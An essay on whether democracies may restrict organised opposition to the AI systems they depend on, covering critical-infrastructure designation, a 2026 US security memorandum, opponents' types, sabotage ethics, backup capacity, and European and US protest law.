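# Restricting organised opposition to AI systems that states rely on

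## AI systems that states rely on and the people who oppose them

Governments now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their defence, intelligence and public administration, and the companies that supply it are building data centres so quickly that the buildings have themselves become a political issue. Opposition has grown too. Some of it comes from residents who object to a data centre next door, some from campaigners who think the most advanced AI is too dangerous to build, some from workers, and a very small part from saboteurs. A state that depends on AI has a reason to protect it, and several ways of doing so restrict its opponents, through heavier penalties for trespass, limits on what people may advocate, bans on organisations or exclusion from certain jobs. The dispute is over when, if ever, a democracy may use these measures.

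Democracies have restricted organised opposition before. West Germany banned its Communist Party in 1956, and the United States screened civil servants and dock workers for their politics early in the Cold War. Restricting opposition to AI would protect a technology that few states relied on five years ago, that is mostly owned by a few private firms, and that many people still think nobody should be building.

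### What counts as critical

Most of this debate borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from American law. Congress enacted the definition in 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, in section 5195c of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Critical infrastructures protection*. A system or asset is critical if it is "so vital to the United States" that its incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety. The test depends only on the consequences of the loss, whether the cause is a storm, a foreign navy or sabotage by a protester.

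Officials have applied the word "critical" loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the national database of critical infrastructure assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then ordered a separate, classified list of the assets whose loss would be catastrophic. It held 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. Penalties that depend on the word "critical" could be applied just as loosely as the database was compiled.

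For whole sectors of the economy there is a second test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed it in a report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, an advocacy paper of August 2026, applies it to AI. It has four criteria:

1. The sector hangs together: its assets, systems or networks do a shared job for the economy, the state or society at large.
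2. Its disruption would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing regulation and governance do not adequately manage the risks that run across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector very broadly, to include models and their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Critical AI infrastructure includes only the AI models, data centres and delivery systems whose failure would seriously damage security, health, safety or the economy. A data centre that mostly serves advertising is part of the sector but is probably not critical infrastructure.

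Governments can protect critical assets in two ways. They can harden an asset with fences, guards and surveillance, and restricting its opponents is a form of hardening. They can also build in redundancy and contingency plans so that any single component becomes less critical, which the Congressional Research Service calls resilience.

### From use to reliance

A state relies on an AI system if, when the system stops, the state cannot perform some public function at an acceptable level for some period. Staff who use a chatbot to draft emails don't make the state reliant on it, because they can write the emails themselves. But a military headquarters that has replaced its imagery analysts with an AI system does rely on that system, because it cannot quickly get the analysts back.

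Most of the public evidence shows that states use AI, not that they rely on it. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. According to a 2024 source, the Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications, but drug reviewers worked for decades without it. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report, which sounds more like a trial than dependence.

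Military command is a better example of a state relying on AI. In 2026 the Deputy Secretary of War, Steve Feinberg, made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", an established programme with its own funding. Maven is software from the data company Palantir that helps commanders find and choose targets, and the decision allows it to spread eventually through the armed forces' command and control. The US military has also used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran. Even here, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how badly an outage would disrupt operations, because that depends on what fallback the services have kept.

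A state can use an AI system without relying on it, as the Dutch government did with SyRI, a system that pooled data from several agencies to flag likely fraud. Civil liberties groups and the trade union federation FNV sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government stopped using the system, and people went on receiving their welfare benefits.

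Using AI can turn into relying on it without anyone deciding that it should. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes how this happens. AI gradually displaces human labour, which leaves fewer people able to step in when something fails, and going back eventually becomes prohibitively expensive. The study compares this process with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to many cyber threats that they still struggle with. AI also depends on the same power, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to manage. The study recommends building in resilience now, while it is still affordable.

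Some officials are less cautious. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend. When a government makes that judgement, its reliance on AI and the speed at which it comes to rely on it are partly its own choice.

### The memorandum of June 2026

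The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, comes closer than any other US policy document to requiring certain AI systems to stay on. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

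The term "commercial entity" suggests that the clause is aimed at suppliers rather than everyone outside government. Fudan University, in a summary of an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interprets it as an attempt to stop vendors from interrupting or altering a service on their own authority. The sanction fits this reading, because agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and a campaign group has no such contract. Waivers of up to a year are available where national security requires them.

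"Adversary" is the looser word, and the memorandum's list of definitions omits it. The surrounding text is about foreign competitors and their militaries and does not mention protest or domestic campaigns. Section 2(d) forbids the national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. However, under the last section, the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, which weakens the promise considerably. The privacy organisation EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) goes further and calls the assurances about rights "lip service".

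Section 4(c) of the memorandum also affects opponents indirectly. It directs agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and these partnerships may include help with vetting personnel and with the physical security of data centres. The memorandum does not restrict campaigners, but help with vetting would give the state some influence over who works at these companies.

### Who has designated what

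The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Hewitt, 2026, *Data centres*, House of Commons Library briefing). A 2022 European Union cybersecurity directive lists data centre providers among its sectors of high criticality, and Australian law has a critical sector for data storage and processing. All three schemes cover the buildings and the services that run from them, but none has a category for AI models.

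The United States has 16 critical sectors, and AI was not one of them as of late November 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called on the president in August to add it. Three months later, Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, described industry groups as still pushing for the designation.

The obstacles to making AI a critical infrastructure sector are partly conceptual. In GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, treats AI as a product of critical infrastructure and only its inputs, such as data centres and communications, as "probably critical". The government also considered making space systems a sector but decided against it in 2024, and senior officials said space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense. Americans for Responsible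 Innovation reply that AI differs because no existing regulator covers its risks and because some of those risks, such as the theft of model weights, have no parallel elsewhere. The point about regulation is reasonable, but the group's main evidence that AI is vital is that every other sector uses it, which is nearly the same reason officials gave for leaving space out.

Bureaucracy is another obstacle to designation. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former homeland security official Matt Hayden predicts that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. CISA is the obvious candidate, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the White House had left CISA off that task force. Designation could still happen with little publicity through ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland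 Security launched in July 2026, which lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors without creating a new one.

In the United States, designating AI as critical infrastructure would mostly change how the government organises help for the sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation list a lead agency, duties to report cyber incidents, security standards, intelligence assessments shared with companies, and faster permits. CyberScoop adds incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Neither list includes a new crime or a limit on demonstrations. State laws that raise the penalty for trespass at critical infrastructure list their own protected sites, so a federal designation would not automatically extend those laws to AI.

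The serious worry is that the designation would let AI companies and federal police share more information about US citizens. For this reason, Boguslaw's sources expect it to serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. This is a prediction from an openly critical magazine, but it is plausible, because a company that reports threats to its data centre has to decide whether the people organising against the data centre are among them.

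In Britain, the change has come through planning law instead. Hewitt explains that local authorities in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that developers can opt to have a government minister decide their application in place of the local council. Residents can still object, but their objections count for less, and the application may be decided by someone who does not stand for election in their town.

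### Who the opponents are

Organised opposition means people acting together, as a party, campaign, union, local group or clandestine cell, to stop, limit or remove AI systems. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both a residents' association and an arsonist. Much of the trouble with restrictions comes from laws that also fail to distinguish between the two.

Local groups against data centres are the most visible part of this opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 US states in its first report, and put the value of the projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025 at $64 billion. Those figures are more than a year and a half old, and the present ones are probably much higher. In Britain, opponents of a proposed 850-acre AI data centre gathered in Bideford on 21 September 2026 (pictured in Carbonez,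 2026, *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*). The following month the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which offers "strategic" developments quicker grid connections if they meet tests of local benefit.

These groups have ordinary grievances about electricity and jobs, which people can hold without having any view on AI. Data centres already use about 2.5 percent of Britain's electricity, and Hewitt expects them to exceed that figure soon, since forecasts have the sector's consumption rising fourfold by 2030. A £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland should bring only 400 permanent jobs on site.

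Campaigners for a pause in AI instead want companies to stop or slow the development of the most capable models, wherever the servers are. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and PauseAI, a standing campaign, began the same year. Activists also demonstrated at the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November 2026 against Anthropic's stock market flotation. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI laboratories have themselves recently called for slowing frontier development on safety grounds, which makes it hard to treat the demand as a sign of hostility to the state.

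Workers have leverage that marchers lack. The Dutch unions went to court over SyRI. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which grew into today's Maven system. Their opposition led Google to let the contract lapse. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and eight years later Maven is a program of record.

Elections involve large numbers of people, but the results are hard to interpret because people vote on many things at once. Boguslaw stretches the evidence by inferring from the US midterms of November 2026 that critics of AI models are a majority of the country. Polls are a better guide to mood. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Being concerned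 is far from joining a group, but candidates and campaigns draw their support from people who are concerned.

Clandestine cells are the smallest type of opposition group. They consist of a few people who sabotage power lines or equipment and claim responsibility in anonymous letters, as Germany's Volcano Group has done. These cells are the reason most often given for restricting the other types.

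### The ladder of restriction

Arson, burglary and hacking are crimes regardless of who commits them or why. A restriction is any legal burden on opposition beyond this ordinary criminal law. Restrictions can be roughly ranked by severity.

1. Offences against facilities raise the penalty for trespass, obstruction or damage at a protected site. They fall on what a person does in a particular place.
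2. Limits on advocacy punish people for urging others to stop or damage a system. They fall on words.
3. Bans dissolve a party or an organisation, or make it a crime to belong to one. They can reach members who have neither done nor said anything unlawful.
4. Exclusion from jobs keeps people out of certain work because of their beliefs or associations. It rests on a guess about what they might do.

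The order is imperfect, because losing a post is a lighter penalty than going to prison for membership of a banned group. But exclusion goes furthest in penalising people for what they merely think, and employers can usually impose it on far less proof than a criminal court would require. Surveillance is not ranked because watching someone places no formal burden on them, but it can accompany every other restriction and frighten people whom nobody has targeted.

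Freedom of speech is one of three rights that limit how far a state can restrict organised opposition to AI systems it relies on. It protects people who express opinions and try to persuade others, including those who argue that a government should switch off a system it values. Most legal systems allow limits on speech but require the state to have a strong reason for them, and US courts are especially reluctant to punish advocacy that falls short of inciting imminent crime.

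Freedom of assembly protects people who gather peacefully to express a view, whether in a street, at a public hearing or outside a data centre. The state may regulate when and where they gather and may stop violence, but it may not forbid a gathering merely because of its message.

Freedom of association is the right to form and join groups, such as residents' committees, political parties and trade unions. Banning a group takes that right from every member, whatever each has done.

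## The argument for restriction and what it must show

The rights to speak, assemble and associate can all yield to a strong enough reason, and the safety of a system that people's lives depend on could be one. The best argument for restricting organised opposition to AI has seven premises:

1. The state must keep vital public functions running.
2. Some AI systems are vital to those functions.
3. Organised opposition endangers those systems.
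4. The ordinary criminal law is not enough to protect them.
5. The proposed restriction would reduce the danger.
6. The restriction would cost less in political freedom than the harm it avoids.
7. The body that decides whom to restrict will decide well.

All seven premises have to be true of the same system, the same group and the same restriction. It isn't enough to show that a hospital depends on one AI system and that somebody once set fire to another company's data centre. Even someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise should be only about 48 percent sure of all seven, if they treat the premises as independent.

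### What would establish each premise

Hardly anyone disputes that a state must keep vital functions running. But officials can stretch this duty to include keeping a particular AI system running. A benefit claimant, for example, needs her payment to arrive, whether software or a clerk approves it.

To show that an AI system is vital, a government would ideally switch it off and measure how long the function it supports continues and who is harmed. Records of past outages and a count of the staff who can still do the work by hand would also help. Figures on how many officials use AI are not enough to show that a system is vital. The evidence that these systems are fragile is better. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a handful of companies build the models on which many other systems run, so one compromised model could damage several services at once, and that most AI data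 centres have only short-term backup power.

The same group offers a sensible test of whether someone endangers a system, which is whether they have both the intent and the capability to do harm. The saboteurs of Germany's Volcano Group meet both conditions, but a residents' association asking its council to refuse planning permission doesn't. The group that offers this test takes its main example of a physical attack from a foreign state, Iran, which struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign information operations could amplify existing domestic resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that supply them. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about what an adversary might do. A government that found such a campaign would have a good reason to expose it, but the residents would still have their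 own complaints about water. Governments have also misjudged threats often enough that they should produce evidence about the particular group they want to restrict.

Arson, burglary and hacking are already crimes, and so is conspiring to commit them. A government that thinks these laws are inadequate would need to produce cases in which police knew of a plan but had no power to stop it, or in which ordinary sentences failed to deter people who knew what they risked. An unsolved arson is evidence of neither, because a heavier penalty doesn't help detectives find the culprit. Criminal law is also not the only protection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that discourage harmful acts, measures that stop them from succeeding, and remedies that limit the damage afterwards. For AI-aided cyberattacks on infrastructure, its remedies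 include redundant systems and plans for rapid repair, which would work just as well after a fire or a storm.

Whether a restriction would reduce the danger is a hard empirical question. Researchers could compare attacks before and after a new law, or between places with and without it, but attacks are so rare that they would probably learn little. A restriction can also affect lawful campaigners rather than attackers, because police can find a campaign with a website and a treasurer much more easily than a cell of four. If the campaign closes, its angriest members lose the colleagues who were telling them to stay within the law.

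A proportionality test, which weighs the harm a restriction avoids against the freedom it takes away, has to count the people who keep quiet out of fear even though the state never targeted them, and the mistakes that go unreported as a result. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which examines automated decisions about welfare, argues that public criticism corrects these systems in a way that no internal feedback can. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a good example. Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to allot hours of home care to disabled people, and dropped it after the people affected, their lawyers and the press campaigned against it and a state court struck it down. Restricting that campaign to protect the system would also have shielded its errors from correction.

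Some of the loss could be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced AI could let a regime entrench itself for a very long time, partly because it is easier to guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. This is speculative, but it matters when weighing the harm of a restriction against the harm of an outage. A restriction on critics might still be in force after voters have lost the power to repeal it, whereas an outage ends once engineers repair the system. That risk is at least a reason to give every restriction an expiry date.

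Trust in the decision-maker should rest on its record of past decisions, independent review, and errors it admitted and corrected. That trust is misplaced if the body bought the system, runs it or is the target of the criticism. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* finds that administrative bodies tend to interpret criticism and demands for transparency as challenges to their authority. An agency that reacts this way is a poor judge of which critics are dangerous.

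### A facility, a service and a policy

The claim that opposition endangers AI systems is vague about what is in danger. It could be a facility, meaning the buildings, machines and cables. It could be the service the facility provides, such as assessing benefit claims. Or it could be the policy of using AI for that purpose.

People can threaten a facility, a service or a policy without threatening the other two. Someone who burns down a half-built data centre destroys a facility, but no service stops. Technicians on strike can halt a service without damaging the equipment. A campaign to end automated assessment threatens only the policy, and everything keeps running unless the campaign wins. The argument for restriction is most persuasive against arson, but the restrictions it supports could easily reach people who only oppose the policy.

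The campaign against a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, is typical of opposition to a policy. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), residents began organising in early 2024 against the proposed $1.5 billion project, with advice and campaign materials from a woman in Indiana who had fought off a similar one. In October the town's Board of Aldermen voted to remove data centres from its permitted land uses, which effectively ended the plan without depriving anyone of a service.

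Opposition of this kind is ordinary politics, because a decision to use AI in government has the same standing as a decision about taxes or roads. Officials made it with authority from voters, and voters may try to reverse it by the same route. If a policy's importance were a reason to restrict its opponents, people would be least free to argue about the decisions that affect them most. Opponents also usually want the public function to continue. The groups that sued over SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, weren't trying to abolish welfare, and the Arkansas campaigners wanted back the care hours they had lost.

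The one important exception to the rule that voters may reverse anything is militant democracy, the doctrine that a state may act against people who would use their political rights to abolish democracy. This exception does not cover opposition to an AI system, because a democracy can stop using the system and remain a democracy.

### One benefits system, stopped in three ways

The best reply is that abruptly withdrawing a system can itself kill people. If a state runs its ambulances or benefit payments on AI and a campaign gets the system switched off at once, people can die just as they could if someone had bombed it. On this view, a threat to the policy also threatens the service, though more slowly.

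Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to assess a million benefit claims a month. It has kept only enough caseworkers to assess 200,000 by hand, so an outage would leave 800,000 claims a month unassessed. Suppose also that three groups all want to end automated assessment permanently.

Tonight, the first group burns down the substation that powers the data centre, endangering the night staff and the firefighters. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that a successful strike on such equipment could take a facility offline for months. If the outage lasts two months, the backlog reaches 1.6 million claims, and nobody has had time to separate the urgent ones from the routine ones. People without savings miss their rent, and some who are already ill could die.

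The technicians who run the system give a week's notice of a strike and stay out for two weeks. The backlog reaches about 400,000 claims. The agency can use the week's notice to clear the most urgent claims, extend awards that are about to lapse and agree emergency cover with the union. Ministers can also end the strike by settling. The harm is still serious, but it is smaller and partly under the government's control.

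Suppose campaigners persuade parliament to repeal the law behind the system, with an 18-month transition. If a caseworker can assess 100 claims a month, the agency needs 8,000 more caseworkers, or about 445 hires a month. If it hires them all in time, there is no backlog and the cost is their salaries. If it has hired only two thirds by the final day, about 267,000 claims a month would go unassessed. But ministers would see the shortfall coming many months ahead and could ask parliament to move the date.

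Suppose parliament repeals the law with effect from tonight. Claims pile up just as they did after the fire, although everyone has acted lawfully. The reply is right that a policy change can be lethal, but the danger comes from the speed of the change. The goal was the same throughout, and we can learn almost nothing about the harm from it.

A state can directly control how quickly a vital system is withdrawn by requiring a minimum transition period for any planned withdrawal, whoever orders it. This rule limits ministers and lawmakers but leaves campaigners free to demand abolition, even immediate abolition. A majority might still override the rule and vote for a reckless deadline, but democracies already run that risk when they vote on wars and health budgets. A court with the power to suspend a dangerous law can do so without silencing the people who campaigned for it.

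Such a rule would also apply to governments, which have made some abrupt changes themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its top models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to one of them amid the government's own dispute with the company (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic on a fast-tracked timetable (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's move shows that a government will accept the disruption of a withdrawal when it wants one. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon could manage without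 AI, because changing suppliers is easier than giving up AI altogether.

A stronger version of the reply is that for some systems no transition would be long enough. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's skills collapse once AI passes a critical level of capability and barely recover if the AI later disappears. The rate at which people relearn depends on the skill they still have, so a society with almost none relearns almost nothing. If taken literally, the model would be a poor guide to handling benefit claims, because people can learn from manuals and retired caseworkers, and the job was originally worked out from scratch.

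The model may fit skills that come only from long practice, such as reading satellite images. In those cases, losing the system to a fire or a supplier's bankruptcy would do the same irreversible damage as a repeal, and silencing critics would not prevent either. The state would therefore need to preserve the skill whether or not anyone opposed the system.

### Civil disobedience and sabotage

Some opponents break the law for what they believe are moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the most widely accepted definition, which John Rawls defended in 1971: a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. This definition covers protesters who sit down at a data centre's gate and wait for the police, but not people who start a fire at night and sign their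 letter with a false name, even if they are sincere.

An uncivil act isn't necessarily wrong. Lai, in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, starts from the common view that we have a duty to obey the law, but that the reasons behind this duty sometimes justify civil disobedience. Lai argues that the same reasons will sometimes justify uncivil disobedience too. Some covert or disruptive acts could therefore be justified, but the argument doesn't establish which ones.

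*Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* is more specific. It treats sabotage as wrong unless there is a strong justification, and finds one in defence: if you may destroy an attacker's weapon to save someone, you may sometimes destroy other property for the same reason. The saboteur has to meet five conditions, adapted from the theory of just war:

- a just cause;
- a reasonable chance of success;
- proportionality, so that the damage is not excessive for the harm it prevents;
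- necessity, so that no less harmful means would do;
- discrimination, so that the act hits only legitimate targets.

The fire at the substation fails most of these conditions. If the system treats claimants unfairly, that could be a just cause, but the agency will have it running again in two months, and the fire hurts the claimants it was meant to help. The fire is also unnecessary while courts and parliament remain open, and campaigners in The Hague and Arkansas won in court. Sabotage of a system that was about to kill people unlawfully, with no time to go to court, would be a much closer case.

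Damage to objects can be less grave than violence against people. Vanderheiden, in *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, rejects attempts to extend the word "terrorism" from attacks on noncombatants to the sabotage of inanimate objects. This seems right for an empty bulldozer but is less convincing for a substation, because people can die when the power fails, and a saboteur who knows this can't excuse himself by saying he only broke a machine.

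A government that restricts lawful campaigning makes sabotage easier to defend. The strongest objection to the fire was that the people who set it had other ways to end the system. If the state bans their organisation or punishes them for arguing, it removes some of those ways. This wouldn't justify the fire, which would still hurt claimants, but it would weaken the case against it.

### Dependence that the government chose

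A government's own decisions can also strengthen the argument for restriction. Suppose the welfare agency lays off its remaining caseworkers. It now depends more on the system, so the same strike would do more harm, although the strikers have changed nothing. A minister who wanted a reason to restrict the system's critics could create one by dismissing the caseworkers. Most ministers would do it only to save money, but it would still strengthen the case for restricting the critics.

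Russell Ayres raised a similar worry about nuclear power in a Harvard law journal in 1975. He predicted that once plutonium was widely used as a fuel, the risk of theft would make infringements of civil liberties seem compelling. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system, yet find stopping it increasingly difficult for lack of a workable alternative. On this account, control depends on whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice. A formal right to withdraw is of little use to voters if every minister tells them that using it would be a catastrophe.

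International law sometimes lets a state plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation to another state. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and the state may not plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about.

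This rule has less authority than it appears to. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that Article 25 reflects established custom, noting that the Commission relied on a court that had itself relied on the Commission's draft. The rule also concerns duties between states, so it is only an analogy for what a government owes its citizens. However, Sloane also observes that necessity is notoriously open to abuse, which is a reason to keep the exclusion, since a state that could benefit from emergencies it caused would have less reason to avoid them.

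A good objection to applying the exclusion strictly is that the claimants didn't dismiss the caseworkers. If a stoppage tonight would leave the claimants without food, the state has to protect them whoever is to blame. I think this objection holds for emergencies but not for anything longer.

A temporary measure to keep payments going can be right even if the government caused the danger. But the government can end that danger by rebuilding its fallback, so it can't keep citing the danger as grounds for restricting its critics.

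German constitutional law suggests that the duty begins even earlier. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the court found part of the Act unconstitutional because it set emission limits only up to 2030 and left most of the effort for later. The court reasoned that if Germany used up most of its carbon budget by then, even serious losses of freedom might become proportionate afterwards. Lawmakers therefore had to take precautionary steps while gentler options remained. In its order, the court added that a law can conflict with basic rights before it does any damage, at least where events "can no longer be corrected".

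A government that dismisses its last caseworkers is like one that uses up its carbon budget. It makes life easier now but leaves its successors to choose between a dangerous stoppage and harsh limits on the people who might cause one. The two cases differ in that the German ruling relies on a constitutional duty to protect the climate, and no equivalent duty covers AI. Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere, while an agency can usually hire people again at a price. The same reasoning still applies to AI. If a state can foresee that its dependence will make restrictions seem necessary, it should limit the dependence first.

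Governments should therefore build backups before they limit dissent. Backups protect a service against storms, bankruptcies and foreign attacks as well as against opponents, and they take away nobody's rights. If a backup would prevent the harm, a restriction isn't necessary. Police needn't wait for a backup to act against arson, which is a crime either way. Some functions, such as intercepting missiles, may be too fast for any human fallback, so their backup would have to be a second system, at another site and preferably from another supplier. A government that thinks even this is impossible should have to explain why before it restricts anyone.

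Regular practice would keep the fallback usable. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people do the work without AI so that they don't lose the skill. The welfare agency could switch off its system one day a month, have caseworkers assess the most urgent claims by hand, and publish how many they completed and how long the rest waited. Those figures would also be the best available evidence of whether the system is vital.

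## Offences that protect facilities and services

Even if a backup keeps benefits flowing after someone cuts the power to a data centre, the state will still want to keep people away from the substation. The ordinary law of trespass, criminal damage and arson already prohibits most of the conduct involved. Offences that protect specific facilities add to it by raising the penalty for the same conduct at certain kinds of site or by punishing interference that used to be lawful. They are the mildest restriction on opposition because people stay free to argue, join groups and vote as they like. The penalties can still be severe, and in Florida a person can get five years in prison for walking onto a marked pipeline site.

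### The human-rights test

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, protects freedom of expression in Article 10 and freedom of peaceful assembly and association in Article 11. A government may limit either right only if it can justify the limit at each of four steps.

1. Basis in law. People must be able to look up the rule and foresee roughly what it forbids. A ban on "disrupting" a data centre might fail if nobody could tell whether a slow march past the gate counts.
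2. Legitimate aim. The Convention lists the aims that a government may pursue. For assemblies they are national security, public safety, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, and protecting the rights of others. Most restrictions pass this step easily, because a minister can nearly always point to public safety.
3. Necessity. The government must show a pressing social need, a restriction capable of meeting it, and no milder measure that would do the job. If a stronger fence would keep intruders out, the government has to explain why it wants longer sentences.
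4. Proportionality in the narrow sense. Even a necessary restriction can cost too much. Judges compare the penalty, and its effect on other people who might protest, with the harm that the restriction prevents.

Lawyers often call the whole test proportionality, after its last step. In that step, English judges ask whether the government has struck a "fair balance", and governments sometimes lose on this question. *Divisional Court quashes Palestine Action proscription* (Metzer, 2026) describes a February judgment against a ban on a protest group. The Home Secretary lost partly on this ground and said she would appeal.

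Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects peaceful assembly in similar terms well beyond Europe. In General Comment 37 (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that blocking traffic or interrupting daily business isn't violence, so a protest doesn't lose its protection merely by being disruptive, and businesses have to tolerate some disruption. The Committee also said that police should normally disperse a peaceful crowd for being disruptive only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". It added that the authorities should, as far as possible, let people gather within sight and sound of their audience, which would rule out most plans to move a data centre protest two miles away.

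The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that the covenant's rights articles do not take direct effect in American courts, so protesters there have to rely on the First Amendment. It allows neutral rules on the time, place and manner of a protest, and gives no general right to protest on someone else's private land.

The leading European case on deliberate disruption is *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania*. In May 2003, Lithuanian farmers angry about falling milk prices had permission to demonstrate at agreed places, but instead drove tractors onto three of the country's main highways and blocked them for about two days while their representatives negotiated with the government. A Lithuanian court convicted five of them of rioting and gave each a 60-day custodial sentence, suspended for a year. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the farmers by four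 votes to three in 2013, but the court's Grand Chamber unanimously reversed that ruling in 2015.

The Grand Chamber accepted that the blockade was peaceful and that Article 11 therefore applied. But it held that purposely obstructing traffic is not at the core of the freedom to assemble, and that a state may punish people, even under criminal law, for intentionally causing serious disruption well beyond what any demonstration in a public place involves. The light sentences helped Lithuania's case, as none of the five went to prison for the offence. The court also repeated that people should not normally face the threat of prison for a peaceful demonstration.

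A government could fairly cite *Kudrevičius* to justify fining people who keep a data centre's gates shut for two days, but the case gives much less support to a year in prison for an afternoon's sit-in. The court counted it against the farmers in that case that they held up drivers who had nothing to do with milk prices. People who sit down at a data centre's gates, by contrast, are obstructing what they object to, which strengthens their claim to be expressing a view but doesn't entitle them to keep the gates closed. The court has upheld action against protesters who physically obstructed a grouse shoot and a whaling ship.

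### From misdemeanour to felony

American states have protected facilities mainly by turning misdemeanours into felonies. A misdemeanour usually carries at most a year in a local jail, while a felony can bring many years in prison. Someone convicted of a felony can also lose a job, a professional licence and, in some states, the right to vote.

The current wave of laws began in Oklahoma in 2017, after protests at Standing Rock had delayed the Dakota Access oil pipeline. French (2023) reports in *A Weapon by the State to Silence Our Voices* that the Oklahoma bill's author cited those protests. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators that drafts bills for others to copy, then based a model bill on Oklahoma's laws. By April 2023, 19 states had laws of this kind.

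ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act*, a model bill based on Oklahoma law, makes it a misdemeanour to enter a fenced or clearly marked facility without permission. The same entry is a felony if the trespasser intends to damage equipment or to "impede or inhibit operations", even if nothing stops working. An organisation that conspires with the trespasser pays a multiple of the individual's fine.

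States have drawn the line in different places. ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker*, which the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law maintains, describes three of them:

| State | What makes it a felony | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama (2022) | Interrupting or interfering with operations while trespassing | 10 years, against 1 year for entry alone |
| Arkansas (2021) | Entering a posted or fenced site | 6 years, or 20 years for causing any "damage" |
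| Florida (2024) | Entering a site after notice that entry is forbidden | 5 years, against 60 days for most trespass |

Florida's maximum penalty is about 30 times the usual one, for a person who may only have walked in. ICNL campaigns against these laws and tends to describe the harshest way a prosecutor could use them, but the steep rise in penalties is a fact.

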